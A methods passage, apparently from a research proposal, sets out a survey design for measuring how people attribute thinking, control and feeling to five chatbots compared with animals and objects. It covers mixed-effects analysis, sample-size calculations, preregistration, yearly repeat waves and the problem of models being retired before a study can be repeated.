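Participants answer the same ten core questions about every target. Three concern thinking (remembering, understanding and reasoning), three concern control (making plans, pursuing goals and holding back), and four concern feeling (joy, fear, distress and contentment). Thinking and control get separate scores because a chatbot may seem good at one and poor at the other. All ten questions make sense for an ant, a baby or a chatbot, even if many people would answer some of the questions with "not at all".

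Three further questions cover hunger, tiredness and physical pain. The team reports these separately and leaves them out of the score for feeling because they hardly apply to software. Participants also estimate how likely each of the five models is to have any subjective experience, and how much it would have if it had any.

A short definition appears beside each question. For distress, it could specify an unpleasant feeling, not just behaving as if upset. Participants answer on a scale from 0 to 100 or choose "don't know", and the team reports how many chose it for each target.

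Everyone answers 13 questions about each of the eight targets, plus the two questions about subjective experience for each model, for a total of 114. This is slightly more than the 104 in Ladak and colleagues' survey. Groups that rate the models twice answer only the ten core questions the first time.

The team can then test measurement invariance, which is whether the questions work the same way for different targets. They probably work similarly for five chatbots, but may not for a chatbot and a dog. If the intercepts differ, the team should not use average scores to claim that people think a model feels less than a dog does. It should say in advance what it will do instead, such as compare the models only with one another and report the animal comparisons question by question.

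### Separating people, questions and conversations

A single rating depends on the model, the person giving it, the question and the conversation that the person happened to read. A *mixed-effects model* (here "model" means an equation, not an AI system) separates these influences:

rating = μ + T + P + PT + I + IT + C + ε

The table explains each term, using an invented rating of 30.

| Term | What it represents | Example |
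|---|---|---|
| μ | The average rating across all people, targets and questions | 25 |
| T, target | How far this AI system is above or below the average | +5 |
| P, participant | Whether this person tends to give high or low ratings | −8 |
| PT, participant by target | This person's particular view of this system | +3 |
| I, item | Whether people tend to give high or low ratings on this question | −2 |
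| IT, item by target | Whether this question brings out something particular about this system | +1 |
| C, conversation | How far this conversation raises or lowers the system's rating | +4 |
| ε | Everything else, such as a careless click | +2 |

The target is a *fixed effect*, because the team wants to know about these five AI systems in particular. The participant, item and conversation terms are *random effects*, because the team treats them as samples from larger populations and estimates how widely they vary. To study the effect of brand, the team adds two fixed effects, one for whether people saw the systems' names and one for whether the names mattered more for some systems than others. For an ant or a rock, the four descriptions take the place of conversations.

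Leaving out C would make the results look more certain than they are. If nine people read the same unusually charming conversation, the equation would count their high ratings as nine independent signs that people see a mind in the AI system. Ladak and colleagues left out a similar term for their images only after checking that it made almost no difference. A team could run the same check for conversations before leaving out C.

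The item terms matter for a similar reason. The main equation in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* has a random effect for participants but none for the 40 capacities. Its results are therefore evidence that the companion video raised ratings on those 40, but weaker evidence about other capacities. The present study has only ten core questions, too few to estimate the variation between questions very precisely, so it should also report the result for each one.

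Some researchers analyze participants' averages and stimuli's averages separately, and accept a result if both analyses are significant. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* reports that this is better than ignoring the stimuli but still doesn't keep false positives at the intended rate. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* (Brysbaert and Debeer, 2025) is a practical introduction to the combined analysis for researchers who know only simpler tests.

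Many ratings of a chatbot's feelings will be exactly zero, but the equation works best when errors are spread fairly evenly around the average. The team should therefore add a second, two-part analysis that estimates whether people give a rating above zero and, if so, how high it is.

### How many people?

The team first has to decide how small a difference it wants to detect. In Ladak and colleagues' survey, the AI systems' averages for experience covered a range of 12 points, so 5 points is a reasonable choice. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, and that one person's ratings of two models have a correlation of 0.5. The differences between the two ratings then have a standard deviation of

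25 × √(2 × (1 − 0.5)) = 25

For a 90% chance of detecting the difference (90% *power*) at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people who must rate both models is

(1.96 + 1.28)² × 25² / 5² ≈ 263

Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 1.28 from the power. If each person rates only one model, the team can't compare the same person's ratings across models, so it needs about 525 people in each group, or 1,050 in total.

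Five models form ten pairs, and testing all ten raises the chance of a false positive. A simple correction divides the 5% significance threshold by ten, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.81 and the required paired sample to about 418.

Groups of 525 are large enough for this and for measuring the effect of a brand, which requires comparing different people. But the formulas ignore differences between conversations. Accounting for those differences, with 175 conversations per model and the assumed spread of 8 points, lowers the power of a corrected comparison within one group to about 79%. Combining the hidden and named groups raises it to about 94%. The power to detect the effect of the brand falls less, because both groups read the same conversations.

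Ladak and colleagues lost 12% of their participants to failed attention checks, so the team should recruit about 2,390 people to end up with 2,100. After a pilot, the team should also test the plan by simulating thousands of data sets with a true difference of 5 points, analysing each one with the full equation, and counting how often the analysis detects the difference. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 simulations to check that their analyses had at least 80% power.

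### A choice with a price

Ratings don't show whether people act on what they say. At the end of the session, participants in the hidden and named groups could earn an extra 50 cents by sending an insulting message. The message would go to one of the five models for half of them and to a simple automated ticket machine for the other half. The team would record how many people turn down the money.

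The refusal rate for the ticket machine shows how much of the reluctance to insult a model is ordinary courtesy. If 40% refuse to insult a model and 30% refuse to insult the machine, courtesy is less likely to explain the ten-point difference. Detecting a difference of that size with 90% power requires about 473 people in each half, and the two groups together provide 525. The team can also check whether people who rated the model higher for feeling were more likely to refuse.

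### Plans and data in the open

A sound study should be *preregistered*, meaning that the team publishes its plan before collecting data. The plan should state the main comparisons, the rule for choosing models and the reasons for excluding participants. The team must not exclude people for answering zero to every question about a chatbot, since that may be their sincere opinion. It also needs to say what it will do if a developer withdraws a model during the study.

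A study can change its plan for good reasons, as long as it reports the changes. Contreras lists every departure from the preregistered plan. Ladak and colleagues say they added control variables such as age and familiarity with AI only after reviewers suggested them.

The team would then publish the questions, scripts, conversations, anonymous ratings and code together. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends publishing such a package so that other teams can run the same tests on other models and later versions. The workflow is for studies of language models themselves, but it also suits studies of mind perception. Another team could put next year's models through the same 35 scripts and ask new participants the same questions.

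### When the model retires

A model can become unavailable between a study's pilot and its publication. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), an experiment on how well people understand explanations of AI systems, used GPT-4o for its validation stage with 63 people and GPT-5.6 Sol for its main stage with 128. It reports both models in a GUIDE-LLM checklist, so readers at least know about the change.

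The dates below show how much time a team has. OpenAI's API dates come from Private DevOps, the ChatGPT app dates from OpenAI (2026), and the Claude dates from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

| Model and access | Date in the model's ID | Notice | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Not shown in the app | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 |
| o3 in OpenAI's API | 16 April 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
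| GPT-5 in OpenAI's API | 7 August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's API | 1 November 2025 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 |

Judging by the dates in their IDs, these API versions last about 15 to 20 months. That is enough time to run a study, but often not enough to publish it and have someone else repeat it. Chen and colleagues, for instance, collected their first data in November 2024 and presented the work 17 months later, in April 2026.

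A model's retirement dates in the app and the API can also be far apart. OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, ten months before the API version was due to be retired. A study using the API that summer would have tested a model people could no longer choose in the app. Anthropic warns that other companies hosting its models may set their own retirement dates.

The team should therefore request a version by its full dated ID, generate all the conversations within a few days, and save them. Once a model is retired, nobody can repeat a live chat with it, but people can still read the saved transcripts.

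### Did the people change, or the models?

Suppose people's average rating of leading chatbots' capacity to feel rises from 20 to 31 in a year. The new models may write more like humans, people may be more willing to see feelings in machines, or they may simply be using higher numbers. Neither a single survey nor two surveys with questions only about "AI" can separate these explanations.

A yearly wave with new participants could separate them, as long as the questions and the descriptions of the rock, hard drive, animals and humans stay exactly the same. Each wave would include saved conversations from the first year and new ones from current models. The invented figures below show how this works.

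| Target | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 50 | 50 |
| Conversations saved from the first wave | 20 | 24 |
| Conversations from current models | 20 | 31 |

The ant's rating hasn't changed, so people are probably using the scale as before. Ratings of the saved conversations have risen by 4 points, which suggests that people now see more feeling in the same text. The remaining 7 points are the difference between the old and new conversations when the same year's participants rate both, so they come from the models. If the ant's rating had also risen by 4 points, the simplest explanation for the rise in the saved conversations' ratings would be a general shift in how people answer.

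Old conversations may seem worse when read beside new ones, so some participants should read only old conversations and others only new ones. Each time the study is run, the sample must match the same population, including in how often people use chatbots. Otherwise, a change in who takes part could look like a change in opinion.

For live chats, the team needs an old model that is still available. An open-weight model is the safest choice, because the team controls its own copy. Anthropic has formally retired Claude Opus 3 but still offers it to paying subscribers and, on request, through its API. It has not promised to do the same for every model.

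### Which studies already meet these standards?

The table compares five studies against the standards that are easiest to check. Contreras's study did not measure mind perception, but it is included as an example of sampling.

| Standard | Ladak and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Colombatto and colleagues (advice experiment) | Kang and colleagues | Contreras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several general-purpose models from different developers | No, only ChatGPT | No, "LLMs" in general | No, only ChatGPT | No, only Claude 3 Opus | Yes, 25 |
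| Names the model being rated, not just the product | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Many samples of each model's own text | No, descriptions | No, videos | No, a description | Yes, 99 passages | Yes, about 12 rated replies per model |
| Comparison entities | Yes, 12 | No | No | No | No |
| Several questions for each kind of capacity | Two each | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Records what participants do | No | Yes, use of answers | Yes, use of advice | No | No |
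| Repeats the questions in a later wave | No | Partly, 10 of 40 | No | No | No |

No study fully meets more than three of the seven standards, and none of the five studies compared people who knew the brand with people who didn't. These gaps reflect trade-offs in design. Ladak and colleagues wanted to place many kinds of AI on one scale, and asking participants to hold a few conversations with each of the 14 systems would have made the survey far too long. The ten-country study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave every participant a live conversation with a named model, but it had no comparison entities and asked only one question about each attribute. Ladak and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, Colombatto and colleagues, and Contreras all preregistered their studies, so at least that standard is easy to meet.

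### Costs and compromises

Chen and colleagues paid participants $15 an hour. At that rate, if a session lasts half an hour, paying 2,390 people would cost about $18,000, plus the recruitment platform's fees and the 50-cent bonuses. Generating 875 short conversations should cost much less. Each yearly wave would need a similar budget, although later waves could leave out the two groups that rate twice.

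Having participants read conversations gives researchers control, but participants lose the sense of being spoken to. A platform such as the one in *HARP* (2026) lets researchers run live chats while varying the model's characteristics, and it can record how people write as well as what they write. But only one person has each live chat, so researchers can't separate the effect of the conversation from that person's general outlook. They could address this by letting some people chat and then, with permission, showing the transcripts to others. Any difference in ratings between those who chatted and those who read the same words would come from taking part.

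Using the API with memory and tools switched off makes the five models easier to compare but less like the products people use. The results wouldn't describe a companion that recalls last month's conversation or a system that works alone for hours. Those need separate studies, in which participants might read a log of a long task. Each extra country would need another full sample, translated scripts and a new test of whether the questions still measure the same things.

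A team with a tenth of the money could drop the control groups, the brand comparison and three of the models. It would need about 263 people, each of whom would read one conversation from each of two models, with the brands hidden, and rate a rock, an ant and an adult. Generating a new pair of conversations for each participant would still sample the models properly, and the standard deviation of 25 points would already include the differences between conversations.
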